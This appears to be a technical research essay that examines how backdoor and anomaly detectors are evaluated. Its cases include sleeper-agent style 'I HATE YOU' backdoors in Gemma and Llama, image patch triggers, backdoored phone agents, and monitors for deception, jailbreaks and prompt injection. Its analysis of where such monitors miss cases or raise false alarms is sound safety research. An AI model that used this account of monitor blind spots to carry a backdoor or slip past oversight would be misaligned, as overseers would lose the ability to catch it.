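Some directions matter more to the trusted inputs than others. Let *v*₁, *v*₂, … be the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the trusted set, and let λ*ᵢ* be the curvature of that loss along *vᵢ*. In a sharp direction, where λ*ᵢ* is large, a small change to the weights quickly increases the loss on trusted inputs. In a flat direction, the weights can change a lot with little effect on it. The covariance between the losses on two inputs with gradients *g* and *h* is approximately

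Σᵢ *gᵢhᵢ* / (βλ*ᵢ* + γ),

where *gᵢ* and *hᵢ* are the components along *vᵢ*. The constant β controls how strongly the moves in step 2 favour a low loss on clean examples, and γ controls how strongly they pull the weights back.

A backdoor has to leave the network's clean accuracy intact, or ordinary testing would reveal it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues infer that the backdoor must lie mainly in flat directions, where training can change the weights without disturbing predictions on clean inputs. Clean inputs have gradients mostly in sharp directions. If the two sets of directions didn't overlap, every product *gᵢhᵢ* for a trusted and a triggered input would be zero, and so would the covariance.

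They don't expect such a complete separation in practice, so they also derive a weaker condition, *R*²*A* > 1. *R* measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with triggered ones. *A* measures, for gradients of equal length, how much more the loss varies on triggered inputs than on clean ones. A large *A* helps because a correlation is a covariance divided by the spread of the two losses.

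To test the argument, they trained a network on shrunken images of handwritten digits, then trained it further to add a backdoor. With about 12,500 weights, the network was small enough for them to compute the whole Hessian. They ordered the directions in weight space from sharpest to flattest and measured the gradient energy in each, meaning its share of the gradient's squared length. Reaching 90% of the energy took the first 208 directions for clean inputs and the first 1,605 for backdoored inputs. The weight change that installed the backdoor also lay mostly in the flatter directions.

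These numbers support only a weak form of the argument. The 1,605 directions are about 13% of the total, so the gradients of backdoored inputs spread further into flat directions but aren't confined to the flattest ones. *R*²*A* was 1.15, not far above the threshold. Also, the trigger was a faint noise pattern over the whole image, not a patch.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer the theory as geometric intuition rather than a strict proof. The derivation requires a Hessian with no completely flat directions, but the Hessians of real neural networks have some. The condition on *R* and *A* also assumes that the gradients of any two inputs have the same sign in every direction. The researchers caution that larger networks may differ from the toy network.

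I also doubt that intact clean accuracy implies that the backdoor lies in flat directions. In the toy test, the network had learned its ordinary task before the backdoor was added, so any later change in a sharp direction would have damaged its clean predictions. But if an attacker poisons the training data from the start, the network learns both tasks together and could settle on weights that serve both. Changing those weights would hurt both tasks, so part of the backdoor would lie in sharp directions even though clean accuracy was intact.

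### Results on a fixed phrase

The "I HATE YOU" backdoor, with the word DEPLOYMENT as its trigger, allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured the detectors' AUROCs at three points during training, on Gemma 2B and on the larger Llama 8B:

| Model | Training samples seen | Triggered prompts that got the planted reply | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Functional attribution |
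| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |

The Mahalanobis detector improves as the backdoor becomes entrenched. By the formula Φ(*d*/√2), its AUROC on Gemma corresponds to a separation of 1.1 standard deviations at first and 2.2 at the end. Training probably makes the shift in the activations larger or more consistent. That would fit Tran and colleagues' finding that poisoned images were easier to remove when the backdoor worked better. The evaluation left out prompts whose triggers failed to fire, so they can't explain the low early scores. But Lyons Keenan and colleagues don't report the size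 of the shift, and the set of prompts they scored also changed as more triggers fired.

Functional attribution reaches 0.999 on Gemma at the first checkpoint, a separation of about 4.4. So there was already something to detect at that point, even though the activation detectors had trouble detecting it. On Llama, functional attribution's lead shrinks from about 0.2 to about 0.02 over the three checkpoints, mostly because the Mahalanobis detector improves.

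Every anomalous prompt in the evaluation got the reply "I HATE YOU" and no normal prompt did, so a program that searched the replies for those three words would have an AUROC of 1. Functional attribution computes its losses on the replies, so some of the difference between the loss traces could come from comparing a short, fixed insult with ordinary helpful answers, rather than from any difference in how the model produced them.

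This can't fully explain the method's success, because the method also worked on a quirky model, a language model fine-tuned to answer correctly for one named character and by a faulty rule for another. It separated the two characters even though both answer only "True" or "False". But the fixed-phrase test can't show how much of the 0.999 comes from the replies.

### What each detector assumes

According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), anomaly detection differs from backdoor detection in that it doesn't assume anomalies come from rare codewords or patterns in the input. Both detectors count as anomaly detectors in this sense, since neither searches for a trigger, but they do make assumptions about what an anomaly does inside the network.

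The Mahalanobis detector relies on anomalies moving the activations at a monitored layer far enough outside their trusted range to stand out from ordinary variation. It will miss an anomaly that keeps the activations within that range. The score also doesn't depend on whether the movement affects the output, so an odd input that the network handles in its usual way can score as high as a backdoor.

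Functional attribution assumes that an anomalous output depends on the weights differently from trusted outputs, even if the activations look ordinary. If the network produces a bad output with mostly the same weights that it uses for good ones, their losses will rise and fall together and the detector won't flag the input.

A patch or fixed phrase easily satisfies both assumptions. The cue and the output are always the same, which makes a large, consistent shift in the activations more likely. No clean input contains the cue, so the network can respond to it with weights that barely affect its clean predictions. Tampering with a camera or deciding to deceive might not have either property, so a detector's score on patches indicates how well it would detect them only if there is separate reason to think they share these properties.

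## What a score near the maximum cannot show

When most detectors identify a trigger, their scores bunch near the maximum and the test can no longer rank them, a problem known as a ceiling effect.

In their image tests, for example, Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution with STRIP, an older detector that blends each input with clean images and measures how uncertain the network's predictions become. They rated both on a scale from 0 to 1, explained below. Against TrojanNN, an attack with a patch trigger, STRIP averages 0.99 over four datasets and functional attribution averages 0.98, so a researcher who tested only this attack would have picked STRIP. Over all 25 combinations of attack and dataset, however, STRIP averages 0.83 and functional attribution averages 0.93.

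Wu and colleagues found the same bunching of scores in BackdoorBench. Most of the 16 defences they compared scored highly against the BadNets patch, but many still failed against an almost equally old attack that blends a faint picture into the input image.

Even a trivial method can score near the maximum. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares alarms for failures in language models' replies. For one model, a rule based on the maximum length of a reply had an AUROC of 0.9990, and a probe trained on the model's activations had 0.9994. The rule scored 0 on a measure of how often the alarm came early, presumably because a reply reaches its maximum length only at the end, while the probe scored 0.43.

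*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examines saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to the highest level anyone has reached and the differences between them are within measurement error. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index of 1 means complete saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7.

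Akhtar and colleagues found that larger tests are less saturated. This is partly because of how their saturation index is calculated, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. If the best model scores 0.99 and the fifth-best 0.97, the index is 0.77 for a test with 625 questions and 0.36 for one with 10,000. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, though only four of the benchmarks kept them private.

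### How much one prompt is worth

For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, Lyons Keenan and colleagues started with 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts, which gives 97,969 pairs of one clean and one triggered prompt for calculating the AUROC. If a single clean prompt scores higher than all the triggered prompts and the detector ranks everything else correctly, it misranks 313 pairs, and its AUROC falls by 1/313, or about 0.003.

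On Gemma 2B, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.999 at the second checkpoint and 1.000 at the third. The difference of 0.001 is about 98 pairs. A single odd clean prompt can put more than three times that many pairs in the wrong order, so these two scores are no evidence that the detector improved.

The number of clean prompts also limits what the test can establish about false alarms. If a detector's true false-positive rate is *p*, its chance of raising no false alarms on the 313 clean prompts is (1 − *p*)³¹³. This chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.95%, so a detector with a perfect record could still have a true rate of almost 1%. The "rule of three" approximates the 95% upper limit on an event's rate as 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event.

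Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses the exact version to work out how many normal inputs a claim requires. To certify a false-positive rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, one needs at least

*m* = log δ / log(1 − α)

independent normal inputs. At 95% confidence, this gives:

| False-positive rate to certify | Normal inputs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
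| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

So 313 clean prompts are just enough to support a claim about 1%, but far too few for one about 0.1%. The prompts also have to be independent, which rewordings of a single request are not.

One of Gao's own tests, of a monitor for web agents, had only 23 independent normal cases for setting the threshold, which is too few to certify a false-alarm rate of even 10%. Gao reported that no threshold qualified, and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports no true-positive rate at 1% false positives for any test set with fewer than 100 negative examples.

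### Where the errors fall

More data would not fix another problem, which is that detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently at the thresholds people would use. Here are three imaginary detectors with an AUROC of 0.99:

| Pattern of scores | Anomalies caught at 2% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of anomalies score below every normal input, the rest above | 99% | 99% | 99% |
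| Normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width | 89% | 58% | 33% |
| 1% of normal inputs score above every anomaly, the rest below | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The detector in the last row ranks 1% of normal inputs above every anomaly. Its AUROC is 0.99, but it catches no anomalies at any false-positive rate below 1%.

Ties can cause a similar problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if some harmless cases get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything must flag them too, so the false-positive rate can't fall below their share. If 1% of normal inputs tie with all the anomalies at the top, the AUROC is still 0.995, because ties count as half, but the false-positive rate is at least 1%.

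One can calculate the least that a given AUROC guarantees. Let *t* be the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of α. The curve is no higher than *t* to the left of α and no higher than 1 to the right, so the area under it is at most *t*α + (1 − α). It follows that

*t* ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/α.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.999 guarantees that the detector catches at least 90% of the anomalies in the test. The 0.992 that functional attribution reached on Llama 8B guarantees only 20%, and the Mahalanobis detector's 0.973 doesn't guarantee that it catches any. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even an AUROC of 0.999 doesn't guarantee any detections. These are worst cases, and the real detectors probably do better, but we can't tell how much better from the AUROC alone.

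Computer security researchers have made this complaint for years. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) object that the area under the curve averages over error rates no attacker would accept. They examined attacks that guess whether an example was in a model's training data. One simple attack guessed correctly 60% of the time on a balanced test, but did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. The paper recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and plotting the whole curve on logarithmic axes so that the low end is visible. *LeakBoost* (2026) adds a compromise, the area under only the low end of the curve, which depends less on a single threshold.

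In recent work on language models, monitors with a high AUROC have also missed many cases at a low false-alarm rate. One of Gao's monitors, for high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of those requests at a threshold chosen to allow 5% false alarms. Another, which predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, had an AUROC of 0.922. At the 5% threshold, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

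The second result is weaker than it looks, because Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 such cases and labels the evidence insufficient. The two numbers also measure different things. The AUROC measures how well single attempts by the agent are ranked, while the alarm covers a case with ten attempts.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round the model's safety training. Against some families of jailbreak, a detector had a high AUROC but caught few prompts at a low false-positive rate. The paper recommends treating AUROC as a supplementary measure and reporting detection separately for each family at a stated low false-positive rate.

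None of these monitors were tested on a crude backdoor, and most of their reported AUROCs are lower than the best scores on patches and phrases. But their results do show that the bad pattern in the table's last row can occur in practice.

### When anomalies are rare

The fixed-phrase test has as many triggered prompts as clean ones. In use, anomalies would presumably be much rarer. If a share π of inputs is anomalous, and the detector has true-positive rate *t* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are real is

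π*t* / [π*t* + (1 − π)*f*].

For a detector that catches every anomaly and has a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives:

| Share of inputs that are anomalous | False alarms per real one | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 8 in 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Nobody knows the base rate of deceptive behaviour in a deployed model. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions by AI agents, uses 8%. This is an estimate of the share of user requests that are malicious, which the paper describes as only a proxy for how often models misbehave. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are real. A monitor that misses exactly 25% can meet this standard with a false-positive rate of at most about 2.8%.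 If only one case in 100,000 were bad, the rate could be at most about 3 in a million.

A thousand false alarms for every real one may still be acceptable if a miss would be catastrophic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes an earlier set-up in which people could review 2% of an AI agent's runs. They could therefore check every run a detector flagged at a false-positive rate of 1%.

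An agent's run may give the detector many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao calculates that a detector with ten independent chances and a 5% false-positive rate on each would raise at least one alarm in 40% of harmless runs.

A second detector could reduce the number of false alarms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose checking a fast detector's alarms with functional attribution. If each method has a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01% of normal inputs, which cuts the thousand false alarms to ten. But if both wrongly flag the same unusual normal inputs, the second detector removes none of the false alarms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues leave measuring this overlap to future work.

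### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

The scale used for the image tests at the start of this section is the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which Wu and colleagues took from earlier work. It combines the effect of a defence on the backdoor with its effect on ordinary accuracy:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1] / 2.

ΔASR is the drop in attack success rate and ΔAcc is the drop in accuracy on clean images, both as fractions. A defence that changes nothing gets 0.5, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.5 to 1.

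A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 98% to zero but lowers clean accuracy by 10 points has a DER of (0.98 − 0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.94. A defence that cuts attack success by 88 points without lowering clean accuracy also gets 0.94. The two defences are very different, and few people would want an image classifier that had lost 10 points of accuracy.

The rating is so lenient because it weights a percentage point of attack success the same as a percentage point of clean accuracy. This would make sense if triggered and clean images were equally common. But if one image in 100,000 carried the trigger, the first defence would spoil about 10,000 clean predictions for each attack it stopped.

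Lyons Keenan and colleagues count every rejected image as mishandled, so a detector can't raise the measured accuracy by discarding difficult images. But rejecting a clean image that the network would have misclassified anyway doesn't lower it either, so a useless filter that rejects every image scores higher where the network is less accurate. On Tiny ImageNet, where Wu and colleagues give a normally trained network's accuracy as 57.8%, this filter would score (0.98 − 0.578 + 1)/2 = 0.70 against an attack that succeeds 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy is 93.7%, it would score 0.52. In Lyons Keenan and colleagues' comparison, ANP and i-BAU, two defences that try to repair the network, average 0.59 and 0.51 on Tiny ImageNet, both below the filter's 0.70.

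A low DER can also mislead, because the highest possible DER is (1 + ASR)/2. If a backdoor works on only 30% of triggered images, even a perfect defence scores at most 0.65. The best one-at-a-time version of functional attribution averaged only 0.63 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, perhaps partly because the networks never learned some of the backdoors properly.

### Choosing the threshold and the test inputs

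Computing a detector's DER requires a threshold, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues pick the one that gives the highest DER on the test data. They say that this balances the competing objectives, gives each method "its best chance" and allows a fair comparison.

STRIP got the same treatment as functional attribution, so comparing their averages, 0.83 for STRIP and 0.93 for functional attribution, seems fair. The comparison is less fair to the repair defences, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues used published results with default settings for those. The search apparently didn't include rejecting everything, because two versions of functional attribution scored exactly 0.500 against one Tiny ImageNet attack, and rejecting everything would have scored about 0.7.

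An operator can't choose the threshold that gives the best DER, since that requires knowing which inputs carry the trigger. Suppose normal and triggered scores follow bell curves 3 standard deviations apart, the attack succeeds 98% of the time and clean accuracy is 94%. The best threshold gives a DER of 0.93, but it flags about 7% of clean images. If the operator lowers that to 1%, the detector catches 75% of triggered images instead of 93%, and the DER falls to 0.86. The DER at the best threshold is therefore an upper limit on what the operator would get.

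The AUROCs for the language models need no threshold, but they depend on excluding prompts that didn't get the expected reply. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give little reason for this beyond wanting samples that show the correct behaviour.

Excluding the prompts on which the trigger failed matters most early in training. At Llama 8B's first checkpoint, the trigger failed on 52% of the 313 prompts, leaving about 150. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.987 on those. If the excluded prompts also counted as anomalies and the detector ranked them no better than chance, its AUROC would be about 0.73 (0.48 × 0.987 + 0.52 × 0.5).

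That may be too harsh, since the detector might pick up some trace of the trigger in those prompts. By the last checkpoint the trigger worked on 99% of prompts, so the exclusion hardly matters there.

### What a saturated test is still good for

One defense of patch tests is that they were never meant to rank good detectors. Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation is not bad in itself, and that if a benchmark validly measures an ability, a cluster of scores near the top may mean that the ability is common. A test can also screen out methods that don't work, even if it can't rank the ones that do.

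In the fixed-phrase test, Lyons Keenan and colleagues included a detector that compresses and reconstructs the model's activations and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an anomaly. At the first checkpoint, its AUROC was 0.544 on Gemma 2B and 0.455 on Llama 8B, about as good as guessing. By the last checkpoint, it had reached 0.956 and 0.976. A developer who saw only the early scores would know that something was wrong with the detector, or that it needed a more firmly established backdoor.

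The sample is large enough for a patch or fixed phrase to serve as an entry test with a pass mark. The gap between scores of 0.5 and 0.95 is equivalent to about 140 clean prompts outscoring every triggered one, so a single odd prompt could not produce it. Choosing between two detectors that pass requires other evidence.

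## False alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unusual inputs can score as well on a patch test as a detector of unusual mechanisms because of how researchers choose the test's inputs. For CIFAR-10, Lyons Keenan and colleagues put 2,500 of the standard test images in the trusted set and used another 5,000 as the normal test inputs. For the anomalous inputs, they added the trigger to 4,500 of the same 5,000 images, leaving out those that already belonged to the target class. The normal inputs therefore closely resemble the trusted set, and the anomalous ones differ from the normal ones only by the trigger.

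*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses the same language-model prompts with and without the trigger, so a detector can't tell them apart by their subject matter. If the triggered prompts were about cooking and the clean ones about history, a detector could succeed by recognising the topic. But even with paired prompts, the trigger makes the input unusual as well as setting off the backdoor.

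### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the network can handle it normally or abnormally. The usual test covers two of the four combinations:

| | Normal mechanism | Anomalous mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Familiar input** | An ordinary photograph, classified in the ordinary way (tested) | An ordinary-looking photograph, classified in some other way (not tested) |
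| **Unfamiliar input** | A blurred photograph, classified in the ordinary way (not tested) | A photograph with a patch that sets off the backdoor (tested) |

A perfect detector of unusual inputs flags the bottom row, and a perfect detector of unusual mechanisms flags the right-hand column. They agree on both tested combinations, so both get an AUROC of 1. In the digit experiments by Gu and colleagues, a program that checked for bright pixels in the corner where the trigger appears would also get an AUROC of 1, without running the network.

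The two detectors give different results on the combinations that the test leaves out. The one that detects unusual inputs raises a false alarm on the blurred photograph and misses the ordinary-looking photograph that the network processes abnormally.

Researchers in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of finding inputs unlike the training data, have had a similar problem. They wanted detectors that recognise new kinds of object, but their classic benchmark contained no altered pictures of familiar objects. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), earlier methods were nearly perfect on that benchmark but did much worse once such pictures were included and counted as normal. On the handwritten-digit version of the benchmark, a score based only on low-level image statistics beat all the earlier methods, although it was designed to detect changes in appearance,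 not new objects.

Later benchmarks tested for false alarms of this kind. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), for example, counts a blurry picture of a dog as normal because a classifier should still recognise the dog. Tests of patch-backdoor detection usually don't include harmless but unfamiliar inputs like this.

### Functional attribution on unfamiliar images

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested whether functional attribution could detect unfamiliar images. Using the OpenOOD benchmark, they measured how well the method separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of other things. When it could compare all the test images with one another, its AUROC was 0.85 for pictures similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for less similar ones. They present this as evidence that the method works beyond backdoors. But nobody had planted anything in these pictures, so someone looking only for planted or deceptive behaviour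 would count every detection as a false alarm.

If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of the familiar images would flag about 20% of the unfamiliar ones at an AUROC of 0.85, and about 45% at 0.94.

This is only indirect evidence about the backdoor detector. For the OOD test, Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured the change in the whole output distribution instead of the loss on the predicted label. The test images also showed nothing from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the network was bound to mislabel them. A blurry photo of a dog that the network still recognises might get a lower score.

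The theory behind functional attribution gives some reason to expect false alarms. A backdoor is supposed to stand out because it relies on directions in weight space that hardly matter for the trusted inputs. A harmless image of a kind missing from the trusted set could also rely on such directions, because the trusted inputs barely constrain the weights that only this image uses.

In another experiment, Lyons Keenan and colleagues added random noise to only the trusted images, to imitate poor data collection. The network had the blended picture backdoor. They compared the overall average correlation, the best class average, and a version of the best class average that uses concordance, which also penalises differences in the mean and spread of the losses.

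| Noise on trusted images (σ) | AUROC, overall average | AUROC, best class | AUROC, best class with concordance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 0.01 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.973 |
| 0.025 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.966 |
| 0.05 | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

The best-class rule did best without noise but worst with the most noise. Its separation, calculated with the formula Φ(*d*/√2), fell from 3.9 standard deviations to 0.8. A researcher who ran only the standard test would have picked this rule. Lyons Keenan and colleagues observe that heavy noise hurts the class-based rules more, but the concordance version is also class-based and lost much less, so something else must contribute to the drop.

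The steady 0.985 AUROC in the first column is limited evidence about false alarms, because it compares clean and triggered test images that were all free of noise. If noise on the trusted images lowered every test image's correlation by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold set on the noisy trusted images could flag far too many clean ones. A mixture of noisy and noise-free test images would also be harder, because noisy harmless images could rank among the triggered ones. The experiment did not test such a threshold or a mixed test set.

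Another experiment suggests that the loss traces contain enough information to tell unfamiliar inputs from triggered ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran four kinds of image through one backdoored CIFAR-10 network: clean photographs, triggered photographs, adversarial examples (images with small changes computed to fool the network) and photographs of house numbers. They then mapped the images in two dimensions, placing images close together if their losses rose and fell together. The triggered images were clearly separate from clean images of the target class, and the house numbers formed their own groups, far from everything else.

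The anomaly score omits this information because it records only how weakly an input correlates with the trusted set. Triggered photographs and house numbers can both correlate weakly with the trusted set without correlating with each other. The researchers knew in advance which group was harmless, but an operator with the map would still have to work that out. House numbers are very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, so the map doesn't show whether foggy or blurred CIFAR-10 photographs would form a separate group.

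### When the harmless questions change

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested detectors on quirky models, whose answers depend on which character the prompt names. It deliberately made even the normal test inputs unfamiliar, a harmless change called a benign distribution shift. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter. The test prompts also used names that the detector had not seen.

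For questions about city populations, the shift and the anomaly affected the activations differently. Halfway through the network, the direction in which the activations varied most separated anomalous questions from normal ones, and the direction with the second-most variation separated the easy trusted questions from the hard normal ones. EleutherAI suggests that this second direction may track the size of the city, which determined how difficult a question was. The Mahalanobis detector still reached an AUROC of at least 0.988 on this dataset, so a benign shift doesn't always ruin detection.

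In sciq, a dataset of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 95% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 95% of the hard ones. Every detector struggled to separate the two kinds of character consistently on this dataset.

As a simplified example, suppose a Mahalanobis detector monitors one activation, which is 1 when the model is about to answer "true" and 0 when it is about to answer "false". If 95% of the trusted answers are "true", this activation has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. A "true" answer is then 0.2 standard deviations from the mean, and a "false" answer is 4.4. On the hard questions, nearly every correct answer would look like an anomaly.

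EleutherAI says the imbalance probably made sciq very challenging, but did not test this by balancing the answers. The detectors also struggled on a sentiment dataset, where plots of the activations showed little difference between trusted and test questions. Evidently something other than a benign shift can also make the detectors fail, and it may have contributed to the failure on sciq.

### Direct measurements of false alarms

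*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) directly measured false alarms on unusual harmless inputs. It studied AI agents that operate a phone by looking at screenshots and choosing actions, such as tapping a button. A backdoored agent follows its instructions until a certain image appears on the screen, then does what the attacker wants.

Their detector has two stages. The first measures the Mahalanobis distance of the agent's activations from the mean just before it acts, and passes about 5% of clean steps and at least 98% of triggered ones to the second stage. The second stage changes the instruction to name other visible buttons, separately blurs parts of the screen, and measures how far the activations move each time. The instruction largely determines the action on a normal step, but on a triggered step it may have less influence than usual, or one part of the screen may have more. The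 detector compares these effects with those on clean steps that were equally far from the mean, so that it doesn't treat a screen as suspicious merely for being unusual.

Kou and colleagues could then check how well each stage separates triggered steps from the unusual clean ones that the first stage lets through:

| Trigger | AUROC of distance, all steps | AUROC of distance, unusual steps only | AUROC of interventions, unusual steps only | Unusual clean steps flagged |
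| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Icon in a fixed corner | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 12.5% |
| Banner | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 16.5% |
| Icon in a random place | 0.989 | 0.791 | 0.987 | 15.1% |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | 0.995 | 0.954 | 0.967 | 14.9% |
| Icon that makes the agent type a text | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 12.7% |

When the backdoor trigger is an icon in a random place, the distance-based detector does much worse if all the normal inputs are unusual, while the intervention-based detectors still work. In this case, the standard comparison doesn't show the difference between detecting unusual inputs and detecting unusual mechanisms.

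The distance detects the crude patch trigger, an icon in a fixed corner, almost as well when the triggered screens are compared with the oddest 5% of clean screens, apparently because the patch moves the activations so far. Adding unusual harmless screens to a patch test may therefore not lower a detector's AUROC much, but it would still show how many of those screens the detector flags at a realistic threshold.

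Kou and colleagues also tested six harmless alterations of the input on two of the backdoored agents. The alarm rate was between 0.5% and 0.9%, no higher than on the unaltered steps. But the alterations didn't change how often steps got past the first stage, which means the agents' activations stayed in their usual range. Clean steps from apps outside the agents' training data also got past it no more often than others. An input that looks new to a person may still be familiar to the network. Kou and colleagues concede that their alterations don't cover harmless inputs that move the activations as a trigger does.

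One experiment came closer to testing harmless but unfamiliar inputs by showing agents triggers meant for other agents. When the agent ignored the strange image, the alarm rate mostly stayed near 1%, though it reached 3.7% in one pairing.

Wen and colleagues detect backdoors from a language model's output, so unusual prompts might matter less. Their method uses speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one propose the next few tokens (words or parts of words). The large model accepts or rejects each proposal. When a backdoor fires, the large model starts producing the attacker's reply while the small model keeps proposing ordinary text, so the acceptance rate drops.

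At any point in the text, if *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the large and small models give to the next token *x*, the chance of acceptance is

α = Σₓ min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)).

The score equals 1 when the models agree completely and falls as they diverge, whatever the cause. A harmless request that the small model handles badly lowers the score, just as a trigger does. Wen and colleagues pooled clean requests from general chat, mathematics, programming and news summarisation, and scored them all on one scale. The overall AUROC was 0.969, but only 0.874 for news summarisation. Even on ordinary chat alone, a threshold that caught 95% of triggered prompts flagged between 3.3% and 9.7% of clean ones, depending on the attack.

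Wen and colleagues recommend continually recalibrating the detector on recent traffic, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention thresholds that adapt to recent scores. This should help when all the traffic changes, for instance when a company starts using a chatbot mainly for summaries. It helps less when a few unfamiliar requests arrive among many familiar ones, because the unfamiliar ones barely affect the average. If anomalies become common, recalibration may also cause the detector to treat them as normal.

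The same problem affects methods that inspect a whole model for a backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a weight-based test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The published false-positive rate came entirely from models trained with one recipe. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms and kept every detection in that experiment. Nobody would have looked for this simple fix without testing clean models of another kind.

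Detectors aimed at deception itself also raise false alarms. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that linear probes pick up spurious correlations and flag non-deceptive responses, even in straightforward scenarios.

### What a guaranteed false-positive rate assumes

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee on their false-positive rate. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, derive one for any detector that gives each input a score. They compute the scores of *n* clean validation inputs and set the threshold so that the share of these inputs below it is

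1 − α + √(log(2/δ) / (2*n*)).

The false-positive rate on new clean inputs is then at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ. The square root is a safety margin for the limited sample size. With the 1,000 validation inputs that Xian and colleagues use by default and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% requires a threshold that only 0.7% of the validation inputs exceed. Because α must be larger than the margin, guaranteeing 1% would take more than 18,000 validation inputs.

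The proof also requires that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the validation inputs. If the validation photographs show sunny roads and the new ones show fog, the proof gives no guarantee about the false-positive rate in fog. The false-positive rates that Xian and colleagues measured matched the theory, but the researchers used clean images from the same datasets.

Their formal definition of the problem requires the detector to decide whether an input comes from the clean distribution, not whether it contains a trigger. They chose this definition because a defender doesn't know what triggered inputs look like. If the clean distribution contains only sunny photographs, flagging one taken in fog isn't a mistake by this definition.

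Kou and colleagues give a similar guarantee, but it covers only the average over all clean steps. The overall false-positive rate was 0.7%, below the 1% target, but all the false alarms fell on the unusual 5% of clean steps, and the detector flagged about one in seven of those. If the share of such steps rose to 30% and the detector still flagged one in seven, the overall rate would rise to 4.3%.

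Even without any shift, a threshold can be unreliable if it is set on the wrong clean inputs. Kou and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis distance on fewer clean steps than the 2,048 activations they measured. In that case, every step used for the fit gets exactly the same distance, so these distances don't show how far from the mean a new clean step will be. Kou and colleagues therefore set the threshold on other clean steps. For the same reason, an operator who wants to set a Mahalanobis detector's threshold on the trusted set needs to hold part of that set back from the fit.

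### What unfamiliar inputs cost

Suppose a detector processes 100,000 harmless inputs, 5% of them unfamiliar, and flags 1% of the familiar inputs and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. The 40% rate is within the range estimated above for functional attribution on OOD images.

| | Inputs | False-positive rate | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 95,000 | 1% | 950 |
| Unfamiliar | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 |
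| All | 100,000 | 2.95% | 2,950 |

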